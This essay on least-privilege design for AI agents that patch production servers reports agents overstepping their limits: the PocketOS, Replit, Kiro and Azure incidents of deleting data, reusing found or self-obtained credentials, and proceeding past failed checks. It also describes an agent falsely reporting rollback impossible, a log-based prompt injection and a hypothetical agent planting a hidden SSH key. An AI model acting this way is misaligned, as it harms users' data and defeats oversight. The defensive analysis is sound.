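# Least-privilege design for AI agents that patch production servers off-hours

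## The patching job, the agent and the rights it holds

A patch is a change that a software maker issues to repair a program, often to close a security hole before attackers use it. Organisations have long automated server patching, and some now give the job to an AI agent, a language model that works towards a goal by issuing commands or calling tools and reading the results. *Automate Patch Server Operations with Governed AI Agents Using LCM*, a demonstration by the vendor Itential, shows an agent patching Linux servers through the automation tool Ansible and opening a change request for the work. An agent needs administrator rights to install system software, and those rights normally cover everything else on the server too. Least-privilege design tries to let the agent patch the server and do little else.

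### What a patching run does

The *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (2022), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the usual order of work. A person or program finds out which updates apply, fetches them and checks that they are genuine, since a patch can come from a rogue source or be tampered with on the way. The person or program then installs them. On Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, one command refreshes the list of available packages and a second installs the newer versions.

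After a patch updates a program on disk, any copy already running keeps using the old, vulnerable code in memory until it restarts. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, says a reboot is the easiest way to be sure that only updated versions are running, but that it disrupts whatever the server was doing. Restarting single services is often enough, though an update to the kernel (the core of the operating system) usually requires a full reboot.

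After the restart, a health check tests whether the patch took effect and the service still responds. Sometimes the check fails. NIST warns that a patch can silently alter security settings or break the software it was meant to fix, in which case the administrator may have to uninstall it, go back to the earlier version or restore the machine from a backup. Recovery requires broader rights than patching does. Installing a package from a known source is a narrow operation, while restoring a server from backup overwrites what is on it. Limits based only on a few nights when patching went well will therefore be too tight for recovery.

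To catch bad updates early, NIST recommends patching a few machines first, the canary group, and waiting to see whether the update causes problems.

The patching happens at night because it involves restarts. Many organisations allow changes to production, the servers that real customers depend on, only within an agreed period called a maintenance window. A weekly window, as in The Practice of System and Network Administration's *Maintenance Windows*, puts risky changes and downtime in the hours when they will affect customers least. Waiting for the window leaves a known hole open, and NIST observes that organisations often postpone routine patches because installing them interrupts operations. Night is also when the fewest staff are awake to notice a mistake, which matters more once an agent does the work.

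### Keys, root and the principle of least privilege

SSH (Secure Shell) is the standard protocol for logging in to a remote server and running commands there. People can log in with a password, but automated jobs mostly use a pair of keys. NIST's *Security of Interactive and Automated Access Management Using Secure Shell (SSH)* (2015) describes how the machine that starts the connection holds a private key, while the server holds the matching public key in a list attached to one of its accounts. Any person or program with the private key can log in to that account and do whatever the account can do. A login by the patching job looks the same as a login by a thief who has copied the key file. An administrator can lock a private key with a passphrase, but nobody is there to type it when a job runs off-hours, so the keys of automated jobs are usually stored on disk unencrypted. Keys, passwords,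 tokens and certificates are all called credentials, meaning that each proves an identity and carries that identity's rights.

The most important account is root, which can do anything on a Unix machine. NIST notes that an intruder who gets into it can read or destroy the data of every account, install deeply hidden back doors, or leave the system unable to start. For more selective access, the program sudo lets a permitted user run certain commands as root without knowing the root password, and an administrator can specify which commands.

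In practice, few automated jobs got such careful treatment. Napier wrote in *Secure Automation* (2004) that, in the environments where he had worked as a system administrator, automation tools that needed any root access ran as unrestricted root, frequently through a key with no passphrase. He blamed incentives rather than laziness, since automation is hard to get working and developers rewarded only for working tools have little reason to do the extra work of restricting them. In 2015 NIST found much the same. Some large enterprises held hundreds of thousands of SSH keys for automated access, and the accounts behind such keys often had far more access than the task needed. An organisation that gives an agent its existing patching key may therefore give it far more access than patching requires.

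The habit breaks the principle of least privilege. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the principle its classic wording in 1975, when they wrote that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that fewer privileges limit the damage from an accident or error. They added that when somebody misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine.

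Napier argued that least privilege is mostly a way to reduce the avenues open to an attacker and has little to do with trust in employees. He was answering administrators who take the principle as an insult, as some do, and ask why a company would hire people it doesn't trust. The same complaint now comes up on behalf of capable models, and his answer applies to them too, because an attacker can still reach root through a very reliable agent that holds a root key.

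The principle of least privilege assumes that somebody can say what "the job" is. Napier advised asking exactly which privileges each tool uses, such as whether it needs to run any command on any host or only to list one directory on three of them. For a conventional script, the answer is in the code.

### How an agent differs from a nightly script

Ubuntu ships with such a script, called unattended-upgrades and documented in *Automatic updates*. By default it runs once a day, refreshes the package lists, installs security updates from permitted sources, skips any package the administrator has blocked, and writes a log. It can also reboot the server at a set time if the administrator allows it. In one logged run, it started at 20:43:25, had replaced two packages by 20:43:39, and scheduled a reboot for 20:45 because one of them required it. Larger organisations use more elaborate routines.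 Red Hat, another Linux company, describes a scheduled one that checks that each server is ready, patches it in its own window, reboots it if necessary, and reports when it is back. In both cases, an administrator can find out in advance what the program is able to do.

Agents are attractive for patching because they can investigate problems that a script wasn't written to handle. If an update fails because the disk is full, a simple script logs an error and leaves the vulnerability unpatched until someone comes in.

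*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's way of working as a model calling tools in a loop. The model only produces text, and ordinary software called the harness runs around it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the harness as the loop that calls the model and routes its tool calls to the systems that carry them out. On a patching night, the harness gives the model its task, and the model replies with a command, such as one to list the pending updates on a server. The harness runs the command over SSH and returns the output to the model, which replies with another command. This continues until the model reports that it has finished. In the simplest set-up, the harness also holds the SSH key. The agent can therefore do to a server only what the harness will run and the harness's credentials permit,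 regardless of what the model proposes.

The agent's commands do not exist until the model writes them. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a phone app serves a fixed purpose, so its developer can declare the permissions it needs and anyone can check the declaration against the code. An agent has no fixed program to check. It works from plain-language requests, which are often vague, and the rights it needs change from one request to the next.

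An agent also takes direction from what it reads, which is partly why it is useful. The release notes of a database update may include an instruction for the administrator to convert a configuration file before restarting, and a good agent will follow it. But the text an agent reads can come from anywhere. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text that makes the agent follow the attacker's instructions. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that this works through the same ability that lets the agent follow legitimate instructions. The two differ in where the instruction came from and how far it changes the task, and current agents lack good ways to judge the source.

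When a script is denied access, it stops or does whatever its author wrote for that case, whereas an agent tends to treat the denial as a problem to solve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of a permission system for its coding agent, describes an agent that began searching configuration files for other credentials after a login failed.

Instructing the agent to patch and do nothing else is an unreliable safeguard. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that a model obeys a rule with some probability, which shifts with the input. If the model refuses a forbidden request 99 times in 100, an attacker can look for the one it allows. File permissions and restricted keys block the same actions every time, provided that someone has configured them correctly.

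### Two hundred servers and one key

Suppose a company runs 200 Linux servers, with a maintenance window on Tuesday from 02:00 to 04:00. One agent patches the servers, starting with a canary group of ten. During the day, the same agent reads logs, tickets and documentation to answer engineers' questions, such as why a server is slow or which version of a database it runs. For both roles, the agent's harness uses a single SSH key that gives root access to all 200 servers and never expires. Rights that exist whether or not a task needs them are called standing access.

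The key works all week, but the agent needs it for patching only during a weekly 2-hour window, so it serves no patching purpose almost 99 per cent of the time. Patching 200 servers one after another in that window would allow 36 seconds for each, which is too short for a reboot, so the agent has to patch many at once. A wrong command can then reach dozens of machines before anyone has looked at the first.

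Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, and each has its counterpart here.

The first is overeager behaviour, in which the agent understands the goal and tries to help, but goes further than the user would approve. For example, an update stops at 02:40 because a database server has run out of disk space. The agent finds a directory of large, old files, deletes them and completes the update, but the files were last month's backups. Anthropic says this behaviour is tricky to catch because it looks like reasonable problem-solving.

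An honest mistake, by contrast, comes from misjudging what an action will affect. The agent reboots one of the servers, "billing-test", early because it assumes from the name that doing so is harmless. But the live billing system has depended on that server since a hurried migration in the spring.

Prompt injection requires an outsider, but the outsider doesn't need a login. Web servers commonly log the addresses that visitors request, so anyone on the internet can put text into those logs. An attacker requests an address worded as a note telling maintenance tools to install a "required" package from the attacker's own site. The agent reads the log during its health check.

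The last case is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. Such an agent could add a second SSH key to the root accounts among the several thousand legitimate changes of a patching night, and so keep its access after the first key is removed. During the Claude 4.6 generation, Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice but tested each model for it before release. That statement does not cover later models.

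Whatever the cause, Anthropic's remedy is to block the action, which greatly simplifies the design of access rights because the designer doesn't have to work out the motive first. If the agent's login doesn't allow it to delete backups, it can't use that login to delete them, whether it is trying to be helpful or following an attacker's orders. The remedy is weakest against honest mistakes, because the patching job has to reboot servers, and permission to reboot the right server very often also allows the agent to reboot the wrong one. Trimming the agent's rights would have saved the backups but probably not the billing system, for which the company needs some check on which server the agent reboots and when.

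The design must therefore specify what the agent may run, on whose behalf, how long its rights last, and who must approve their use. At the company with 200 servers, the agent may currently run anything without approval, at any hour of the week, for anyone who can get text into its input.

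## Damage done by agents with too much access

Several companies have publicly described how an agent deleted live data, leaked information or shut down the wrong machine. The well-documented cases all come from software development and cloud operations rather than off-hours patching, but agents there also hold credentials for live systems and choose their own commands.

### PocketOS and the domain token

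On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post that founder Jer Crane wrote the next day.

The agent ran in the coding tool Cursor, on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine job in staging, a copy of the system used for testing, it ran into a credential mismatch. To fix the problem, it set out to delete a volume, a unit of disk storage, at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS. It searched for an access token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the job.

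PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains, but Railway also accepted it for other operations, including deleting production volumes. The agent sent a single request that, in nine seconds, deleted the production database and the backups Railway stored in the same volume.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild the missing reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

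Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab later wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company had recovered the database in full. The agent's request had made the ordinary backups look unavailable, but Railway keeps separate disaster backups off-site. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from SF-based Cursor goes haywire, deletes database*, reported that Crane also said the data was back. Crane and his customers faced about 30 hours of disruption and a lot of manual work, but the lasting harm was much smaller than he feared when he wrote his post.

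Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been restricted. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens cannot be restricted, so that "every token is effectively root". Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, limited to one workspace or to one project and environment, and that PocketOS had one covering the whole account. He conceded that Railway's set-up process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required.

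A token limited to staging would probably have saved the database. But PocketOS made the token to change domains, and if those domains belonged to live services, the token had to work in production. Abdelwahab lists tokens that differ in how much of an account they cover, but he mentions none that allows domain changes while forbidding deletions, though he does mention finer permissions for outside apps that connect through a user's login. By his description, then, choosing the right token might not have been enough to protect the database.

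Railway also deleted a volume immediately, with no time to undo it, when a program sent the request directly. A person who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, and Railway has since given programs the same 48 hours.

PocketOS had a written rule telling the agent never to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent quoted that rule and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This answer is weak evidence of what went wrong, although Crane treats it as a confession, because a model asked to explain itself produces a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. It is much better established that the rule was in place and the agent deleted the volume anyway.

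For a patching agent, the most worrying detail is that the token was in a file the agent could read, although nobody had given it to the agent for this job. Anthropic's coding agent behaved similarly after a failed login. An agent with root can read practically every file on a server, including those where other programs store their passwords. An inventory of the agent's rights that lists only the SSH key will miss most of these passwords.

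### Replit's code freeze

Replit offers an agent that builds and runs software from plain-language requests. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was testing it on a project with a live database. According to his social media posts, which Fortune reported that month, the project was under a "code and action freeze", a period in which nobody may change production systems. The agent deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies anyway.

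The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data manually. If he had believed the agent, he might have started rebuilding records that he could have restored. He told Fortune that he should have challenged what it told him. A patching agent's report that a server is healthy, or that a failed update cannot be reversed, is also model output, so a person or another system needs to check it.

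Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent working in development had deleted production data and wrote that this "should never be possible". Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones, improved its rollback system, and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

These repairs suggest that the freeze had lacked technical enforcement. It was an instruction to the agent, and the production database kept accepting the agent's commands throughout. A maintenance window is a similar kind of rule. If the company with 200 servers tells its agent to patch only in the Tuesday window but leaves the agent's SSH key valid all week, it relies, as Lemkin did, on the agent following the instruction.

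### Amazon and the Kiro outage

In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS). The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. In mid-December 2025, engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro carry out some changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a customer-facing system for 13 hours. AWS treated the tool as an extension of the engineer and gave it the same permissions. Such a change normally needs a second person's approval, but the engineers didn't need it here.

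In a rebuttal the next day, Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same could have happened with any developer tool or with a person typing commands. It said the interruption was brief, affected only Cost Explorer (a service for tracking cloud spending) in one of 39 regions, and prompted no customer inquiries. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role "with broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

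In its rebuttal, Amazon gives no duration and neither confirms nor denies that Kiro chose to delete the environment. The two sides do largely agree that an engineer had more access rights than intended and that the agent used them. Amazon is right that a person in that role could also have deleted the environment, but it does not address whether a person would have thought this a sensible way to make the changes.

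A narrower role would have prevented the deletion whether the bad decision was Kiro's or the engineer's, so this argument matters little for designing access rights. Amazon's remedy included mandatory peer review for production access, the check the *Financial Times* had found missing. The Stack noted that Amazon didn't say who counts as a peer, or whether the rule applies when an agent gets access.

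The *Financial Times* also reported a second outage, involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". A further dispute in March concerned Amazon's shopping business. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) describes a briefing note, seen by the *Financial Times*, that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a run of incidents. Fortune (2026) added that, according to CNBC, the reference to AI was removed from the note before the meeting it was prepared for. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that the cause was unrelated to AI. An outsider can't tell whether the reference was removed because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing.

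### Four failures of Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs problems in cloud systems (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping services running). It is the system most similar to a patching agent discussed here, because it reads logs and alerts and then acts on production. Microsoft disclosed four cases in which the agent went wrong, none of which involved an attacker.

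In one incident during an early test, an agent's short-lived credential for GitHub, a service that stores program code, expired. The harness was supposed to decide what access the agent got next, but the agent asked a researcher to complete a login, and the researcher did. The agent saved the resulting credential for reuse and could then renew its access without the harness, even though the first credential had expired as intended. Expiry dates protect a system only if the agent can't get a replacement credential another way.

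In two other cases, information ended up where it should not have. In one, the agent had to interpret a screenshot attached to an alert but had no tool for reading images, so it sent the screenshot to a free text-recognition service on the public internet. The screenshot was one of Microsoft's test images, so no customer data leaked, but nothing in the set-up would have stopped the agent from sending a customer's screenshot to the same service.

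The other leak began when the agent found a credential in a customer's code during an investigation. It quoted the credential in its findings and saved it to its long-term memory with a note never to use it. The note didn't help, because the credential was now in two more places that nobody would think to check when replacing exposed credentials. Server logs and configuration files contain passwords too, so a patching agent that reads them during a health check could easily make the same mistake.

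The fourth case involved a virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares physical hardware with others. The agent was allowed to deallocate such machines (shut them down and release the hardware) after completing five safety checks. After the third check, the logging service became unavailable. The agent should have stopped and called a person, but it matched the situation to a case in its memory where deallocation had been safe, and went ahead. Microsoft doesn't say what the machine was doing or whether anyone lost work.

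Microsoft calls this case "Right authority, wrong action." Removing unneeded rights would not have helped, because the agent's job included deallocating machines. Microsoft required approval for some actions, but its policy did not cover the path the agent took. A patching agent could fail in the same way if the monitoring system goes down while a canary group of ten servers is restarting. The agent then can't tell whether those servers are healthy, but it has a record that last month's patches went fine. Whether it continues to the other 190 should not depend on how much weight it gives that record. Microsoft has since redesigned the product so that software outside the agent's reach enforces the limits.

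### Reports from servers in late 2026

In the bug report *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, a user called lasertiger describes a case much closer to patching. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was running the model GPT-6 Sol on a Linux machine in Amazon's cloud, and the user asked it for a reboot. By the user's account, the agent wrecked systemd, the program that starts and supervises all others on most Linux systems, destroyed containers (isolated packages in which applications run), and ran scripts unrelated to the request. The user puts the cost at more than $10,000.

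If the report is accurate, the agent did far more than the job required, because rebooting is one of the narrowest operations in a patching run. With a login that could only restart the machine, the agent could not have damaged systemd. But this is one customer's complaint against a supplier, which is weak evidence on its own.

The Swedish broadcaster TV4 investigated the loss of the finished second series of *The Challenge Sverige* in a case from October, and found that a person had deleted it by mistake and that AI played no part. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported this four days after Tom's Hardware published *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The Tom's Hardware article repeated a report by the newspaper *Aftonbladet*, whose sources said an agent with access to a production server had wiped the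 series. Nobody had reported what the alleged agent's job on the server was. Both articles mention a failed backup. TV4 has moved the launch to 2027 while editors recut the series from the raw footage.

The story was believable because agents had done similar things before. Someone compiling agent incidents in mid-October could have included it in good faith and would now need to remove it.

### How far to trust the accounts

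The strongest evidence in these cases is the companies' own admissions. Railway confirmed that a token from its system could delete a customer's database in one request, though it had a strong incentive to deny this. Masad confirmed that Replit's agent had reached production from development, and Microsoft voluntarily disclosed its failures. These statements leave little doubt that agents with excessive access have caused damage of this kind.

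On most other points, the reader has to rely on one interested party. Crane was writing during a crisis, angry with two suppliers and already in touch with lawyers. Abdelwahab's reply also recommends Railway's own products for agents, Amazon sells Kiro, and Microsoft's disclosures lead into a description of its improved design. The outside experts have interests too. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, the head of Keeper Security calls the PocketOS deletion "an access control failure". He may well be right, but his company sells access-control software.

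Incident databases have the same problem because they draw on the same early reports. The incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development has an entry titled *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The entry's AI-written summary lists "significant data loss" but doesn't mention the recovery.

The cases are also self-selected. Leib reported that Crane's post had drawn more than 6.8 million views within days, but a company has little reason to publicize a server it restored overnight or an agent that has patched for a year without trouble. Public accounts therefore miss an unknown number of failures and nearly all of the successes.

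The security company Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused harm without any attacker. Cyera sells protection against such harm, but the larger problem is that we can't calculate a failure rate without knowing the total number of agent runs. If the cases came from 10,000 runs, almost 2 per cent of runs went wrong, and no sensible company would let an agent near a production server. If they came from 100 million runs, the rate would be about two in a million.

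Even a reliable failure rate for agents would not show whether they make patching riskier unless it were compared with the rate for scripts and people doing the same work on similar servers. Updates also cause outages when no agent is involved. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists problems in November 2026 at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and two US government agencies that appeared to come from routine updates, security patches or other malfunctions. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but its rebuttal contains no figures.

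The accounts also can't establish whether a missing limit would have prevented the damage, because they only describe what happened without it. The PocketOS agent went looking for a token, and if the domain token had been unable to delete volumes, the agent might have given up or found another.

Subject to that caution, the table compares the seven better-documented incidents on the four questions a design must answer. Each cell gives any gap that the accounts describe or clearly imply. Most of the cells without a gap are in the two middle columns, possibly only because the accounts seldom specify whose authority the agent was using or how long its access had been valid.

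| Incident | What may the agent run? | On whose behalf? | For how long? | Who must approve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | The token allowed deletion of production volumes during a staging job | A token made for domain changes worked for an unrelated job | The token was long-lived and usable at any hour | Nobody, and direct requests had no undo period |
| Replit | An agent in development could delete production data | No gap reported | Write access continued through the freeze | The user, but only a written instruction required it |
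| Kiro | The engineer's role allowed more than intended | The tool had all of the engineer's permissions | No gap reported | No second person, according to the *Financial Times* |
| Azure SRE Agent: new credential | The agent could obtain and store its own credentials | A researcher's login replaced the access that the harness had assigned | The agent regained access after its credential expired | A researcher completed the login, with no separate review |
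| Azure SRE Agent: image | The agent could send data to an outside service | No gap reported | No gap reported | Nobody |
| Azure SRE Agent: secret | The agent could copy a customer's secret into its memory | No gap reported | The copy outlasted the investigation | No gap reported |
| Azure SRE Agent: virtual machine | No gap, since the job included deallocating machines | No gap reported | No gap reported | The approval policy did not cover the path that the agent used |

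## Limiting the agent to patching commands

In six of the seven better-documented incidents, the agent could do something its job did not require. The company with 200 servers has an extreme version of this problem because its agent logs in as root and can run anything. An administrator can narrow that access by replacing the root login with a list of permitted commands, then with one fixed program, and finally with a handful of patching operations. The list protects far less than it seems to, though it is the obvious place to start.

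### The root shell

The agent's current login gives it a root shell, a program that runs commands as root. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and other Google engineers, explains why automated jobs so often get shell access. The access usually exists already, and a job that logs in over SSH, changes a file and restarts a service needs very little new code. But shell access also lets the job stop the service for good, start a different program in its place, or read any data its account can read. A bug in the job can take down every server at once.

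Shell sessions are also hard to audit. A log entry for the start of a session doesn't show what happened in it, and Barrett and colleagues note that even a full transcript can be difficult to review. An agent's harness can improve on this by recording each command the model writes, but if the agent writes a script and then runs it, a reviewer has to recover the script as it was when it ran to learn what it did.

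Barrett and colleagues recommend giving each administrative job its own small interface, for people as well as programs. Google's reliability engineers are trying to end direct human access to production, a goal they call Zero Touch, so that staff make changes only through tools with predictable effects. An agent restricted in this way has roughly the same kind of access that Google plans for its own engineers.

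### Why a list of allowed commands leaks

The company could give its agent an ordinary account and use sudo to let it run five commands as root: refresh the package list, install updates, restart a service, view a log and reboot. These commands appear to limit the agent to patching.

Napier warned that users can easily turn the most obvious sudo configurations into unlimited root access. His examples of unsafe permissions include text editors, programs for paging through long files, commands that change a file's owner, and anything that can write to a file of the user's choice. These are unsafe because sudo normally checks a command only when it starts. According to the copy of sudo's manual hosted by Arch Linux, a program started by sudo can then do anything, including run other programs. Many ordinary tools have a feature for running other programs, so permission to view a log as root may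 amount to permission to run anything as root.

Administrators also write looser rules than they intend. A wildcard meant to cover the dated copies of one log can match a request that names other files too. A list that allows everything except certain dangerous commands is worse. The manual describes such exclusions as advisory at best, since a user can copy a forbidden program and run it under another name.

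Sudo can stop a permitted program from starting others, or check each new program against its rules. Neither measure suits a package installer, which has to start other programs. A complete ban would make many updates fail, and with checking, the administrator would have to permit whatever the packages' makers had chosen to run. Neither measure stops a program running as root from overwriting important files itself.

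The installer is the largest gap in these limits, because software packages often contain scripts that prepare the system for their files. For Debian, the version of Linux on which Ubuntu is based, the policy *Package maintainer scripts and installation procedure* provides for four scripts, which run before and after installation and removal. An upgrade runs scripts from both the old and new versions of a package. RPM (2026), the package system that Red Hat uses, likewise runs "arbitrary programs" at set stages. In a message quoted in *Limiting the power of packages* (2018), Lars Wirzenius wrote that Debian's scripts run as root "and can thus do anything".

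Removing the scripts would not be enough. The reply to Wirzenius lists ways a package's files alone can lead to root, including scheduled jobs and changes to sudo's rules. An agent that may install any package can therefore do anything, however few the other commands it is allowed. Todd Miller, who maintains sudo, made much the same point in a message about sudo and Debian's installer, which Bradshaw (2015) quotes in *sudo & apt-get*. Miller told a user who was worried about something else that untrusted packages were the real danger.

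An imperfect list of permitted commands may be good enough for an honest administrator, who has no reason to look for a way around it. An agent might find one while trying to be helpful. For example, if the disk fills up overnight and deleting files is not on the list, the agent might notice that one of its permitted programs can run others. It could then use that program to free up space and delete last month's backups.

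Napier's remedy was to write a wrapper, a small script that does one job, and grant sudo permission for that script alone. In one of his examples, a program needed to check a user's password. He wrote a helper that reports only whether the current user's password is correct, so the program didn't need to read the file of stored passwords.

Ansible, the tool in Itential's demonstration, can't work from a list of permitted commands. *Understanding privilege escalation*, in Ansible's documentation for version 2.10, explains that Ansible fills in the settings of a small program called a module, copies it to the server under a temporary name that changes every time, and runs it there. If the sudo rules permit only the usual command for restarting services, sudo blocks the temporary file because it doesn't match. A rule that permitted any temporary file would permit everything. The documentation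 recommends either an account without such limits or a separate Red Hat product that manages access to the SSH credentials.

An agent that patches through Ansible relies on an account with general root access. The company has to restrict the agent's access to Ansible by letting the agent start a few prepared jobs but not write new ones or log in as Ansible's account.

### Forced commands

SSH can restrict a key to one command. If an administrator writes a command in front of a key in a server's list of accepted public keys, the server runs that command whenever someone logs in with the key, even if they requested a different one, and doesn't give them a shell. This is usually called a forced command, though Napier calls it a command key. In his example, the command is a script that changes where a web server writes its error log and then restarts the web server.

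Napier adds several restrictions. One is a server setting that makes the root account accept only command keys, so nobody can use SSH to log in directly to a root shell. Another limits a key to connections from certain machines. Often the key doesn't need to belong to root. In a second version of his example, a special account can write to the one configuration file and use sudo for the one restart command.

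Oracle's *Configuring the OpenSSH Server For User Access* documents the same limits on commands and source addresses. It recommends the command limit for scripted jobs whose keys may lack a passphrase, as an off-hours agent's key usually does. The address limit helps against a thief who copies the key to another computer, but not against the agent itself, which connects from the permitted machine. SSH certificates, which are signed credentials with an expiry date, can also carry a forced command.

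A fixed script with no input is too rigid for patching because the updates differ from week to week. SSH passes the caller's request to the forced program as text, so the program can check it against a short list of valid requests and reject everything else. Simplified Guide's *restrict authorized keys command* adds that only root should be able to edit the program, since anyone who can change it can widen what the key permits.

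Barrett and colleagues compare forced commands with three other ways of sending a new configuration file to a group of web servers. The table applies their ratings to patching. The ratings are the judgements of experienced engineers and are not based on measurements.

| | Shell over SSH | Existing update service | Forced command | Purpose-built patch service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can request | Almost anything | Depends on the service | A few operations | A few operations |
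| Already in place | Likely | Yes | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Complexity | High | High | Low | Medium |
| Room for growth | Moderate | Moderate, but reusable | Poor | Moderate |
| Quality of the log | Poor | Good | Good | Good |
| Fit with least privilege | Poor | Varies | Good | Good |

The shell rates poorly for complexity although it needs little new code, presumably because its interface is so large. Forced commands are hard to extend to many actions, and Barrett and colleagues advise organisations that need many actions to build on an existing service framework instead. Patching needs about five actions, so this weakness matters little to the company with 200 servers.

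Some vendors already connect their update services to agents. SUSE, a Linux company, has a technical preview that lets an agent list systems, find missing security updates, and schedule patches and reboots. Red Hat's *Connecting AI applications to the MCP server for Satellite* describes a connection that lets an AI application look up which machines need patching. These connections give an agent much less access than a shell would, but that access can expand quickly. In openSUSE's *enable more features in mcp server uyuni*, a contributor to a related open-source project reports letting agents create groups of systems and move machines between them. If one of those groups is the canary group, the agent can change which servers are in it.

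The service behind such an interface also keeps its own access rights. GCVE (2025), a register of security flaws, lists one in SUSE's management server that let anyone who could connect to the server run any command as root on any machine it managed. Restricting the agent's requests to a management server does not protect against such a flaw.

### A patch interface for the 200 servers

If the company chooses forced commands, it removes the agent's root key from all 200 servers and creates an ordinary account called patchbot on each. The sketch below shows the settings for one server.

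```
# Key list for patchbot (one line, editable only by root)
restrict,from="192.0.2.10",command="/usr/local/sbin/patch-gate" ssh-ed25519 AAAA... agent

# sudo: the only program patchbot may run as root
patchbot ALL=(root) NOPASSWD: /usr/local/sbin/patch-run

# Settings for patch-run
operations  = status, plan, apply, reboot, rollback
snapshots   = approved list on the package server
plan_key    = public key of the plan signer
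limiter_key = public key of the rate limiter
```

The "restrict" option turns off the extra SSH features that Napier disabled one by one, and "from" sets the only address from which the key works. The forced command, patch-gate, receives the agent's request and can call patch-run to carry out five operations, which make up the patch interface. The plan signer and the rate limiter run on a separate machine that the agent can't log in to.

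| Operation | Accepts | Refuses |
|---|---|---|
| status | No input | Requests for files, logs or other commands |
| plan | The date of an approved package snapshot | Package names, versions and download addresses |
| apply | The number of a signed plan | A plan that is unsigned, expired or meant for other servers, and any server whose turn has not come |
| reboot | The number of a plan already applied to this server | A reboot that the plan does not include, and any server whose turn has not come |
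| rollback | The number of a plan applied here in the past 24 hours | Any version except the one installed before the plan, and any server the limiter has not cleared |

For example, for the window on 8 December, the agent connects to a server called web-014 and sends the request "apply 2291". Running without special rights, patch-gate checks that the request is one of the five words followed by at most one number or date. It rejects malformed requests without trying to repair them, and it never passes the text to a shell, where stray punctuation could turn one command into two.

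Running as root, patch-run repeats the check so that a flaw in patch-gate alone cannot let a bad request through. It fetches plan 2291, verifies the signature, and confirms that the plan is still valid and includes web-014. It then compares the packages on the server with those the plan was based on. If an engineer changed one of them on Monday, patch-run stops and the server needs a new plan. Otherwise, it requests permission from the rate limiter to change web-014 now, then installs the listed versions.

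Afterwards, patch-run has to compare the result with the plan, because an installer can finish with only part of the work done. If a package's pre-installation script fails, RPM skips that package but still installs the others in the batch, even those now missing a dependency. On Debian, a failure in the final configuration step leaves a package half-configured. Debian requires package scripts to be safe to run twice, so the agent may send the same "apply" request again. The agent has no operation to cancel an installation midway, because doing so could leave the server in a worse state than either the old or the new version.

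The "plan" operation changes nothing. The server lists the updates that the chosen snapshot contains for it, with exact versions, and sends this draft plan directly to the plan signer. The agent receives a number and a summary but never handles the draft.

The reply to a "status" request has fixed fields: package versions, free disk space, whether the server needs a reboot, and a health result of healthy, unhealthy or unknown. It contains no text from logs, so an instruction that an attacker has planted in a web server's log can't reach the agent through this interface.

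Rollback is the least reliable of the five operations. RPM can't undo an installation. Debian's installer keeps the old files and tries to restore them after an error, but only up to a stage that Debian policy calls "the point of no return". The "rollback" operation therefore has to reinstall the previous packages, which runs their scripts as root. If the update converted a database to a new format, the older program may not be able to read it. A successful rollback also brings back the security hole that the update fixed, so the operation covers only recent plans and runs only if the rate limiter allows it.

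If rollback fails, an engineer has to restore the server from a backup, because the agent isn't permitted to. The engineer uses break-glass access, an emergency login that bypasses the normal controls and that others review closely afterwards. Barrett and colleagues treat frequent use of such access as a sign that the normal interface lacks an operation. If full disks stop updates every month, for example, the company could add an operation that deletes only the installer's old downloads.

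This interface would have prevented three of the four failures imagined for the company earlier, because it has no operation that deletes backups, installs a package from an attacker's site or adds an SSH key to the root account. It may not prevent the fourth, the early reboot of "billing-test". The agent can no longer choose when to reboot the server, but the plan may still restart the live billing system at a bad time if the company's records list that server as unimportant, so somebody has to correct those records.

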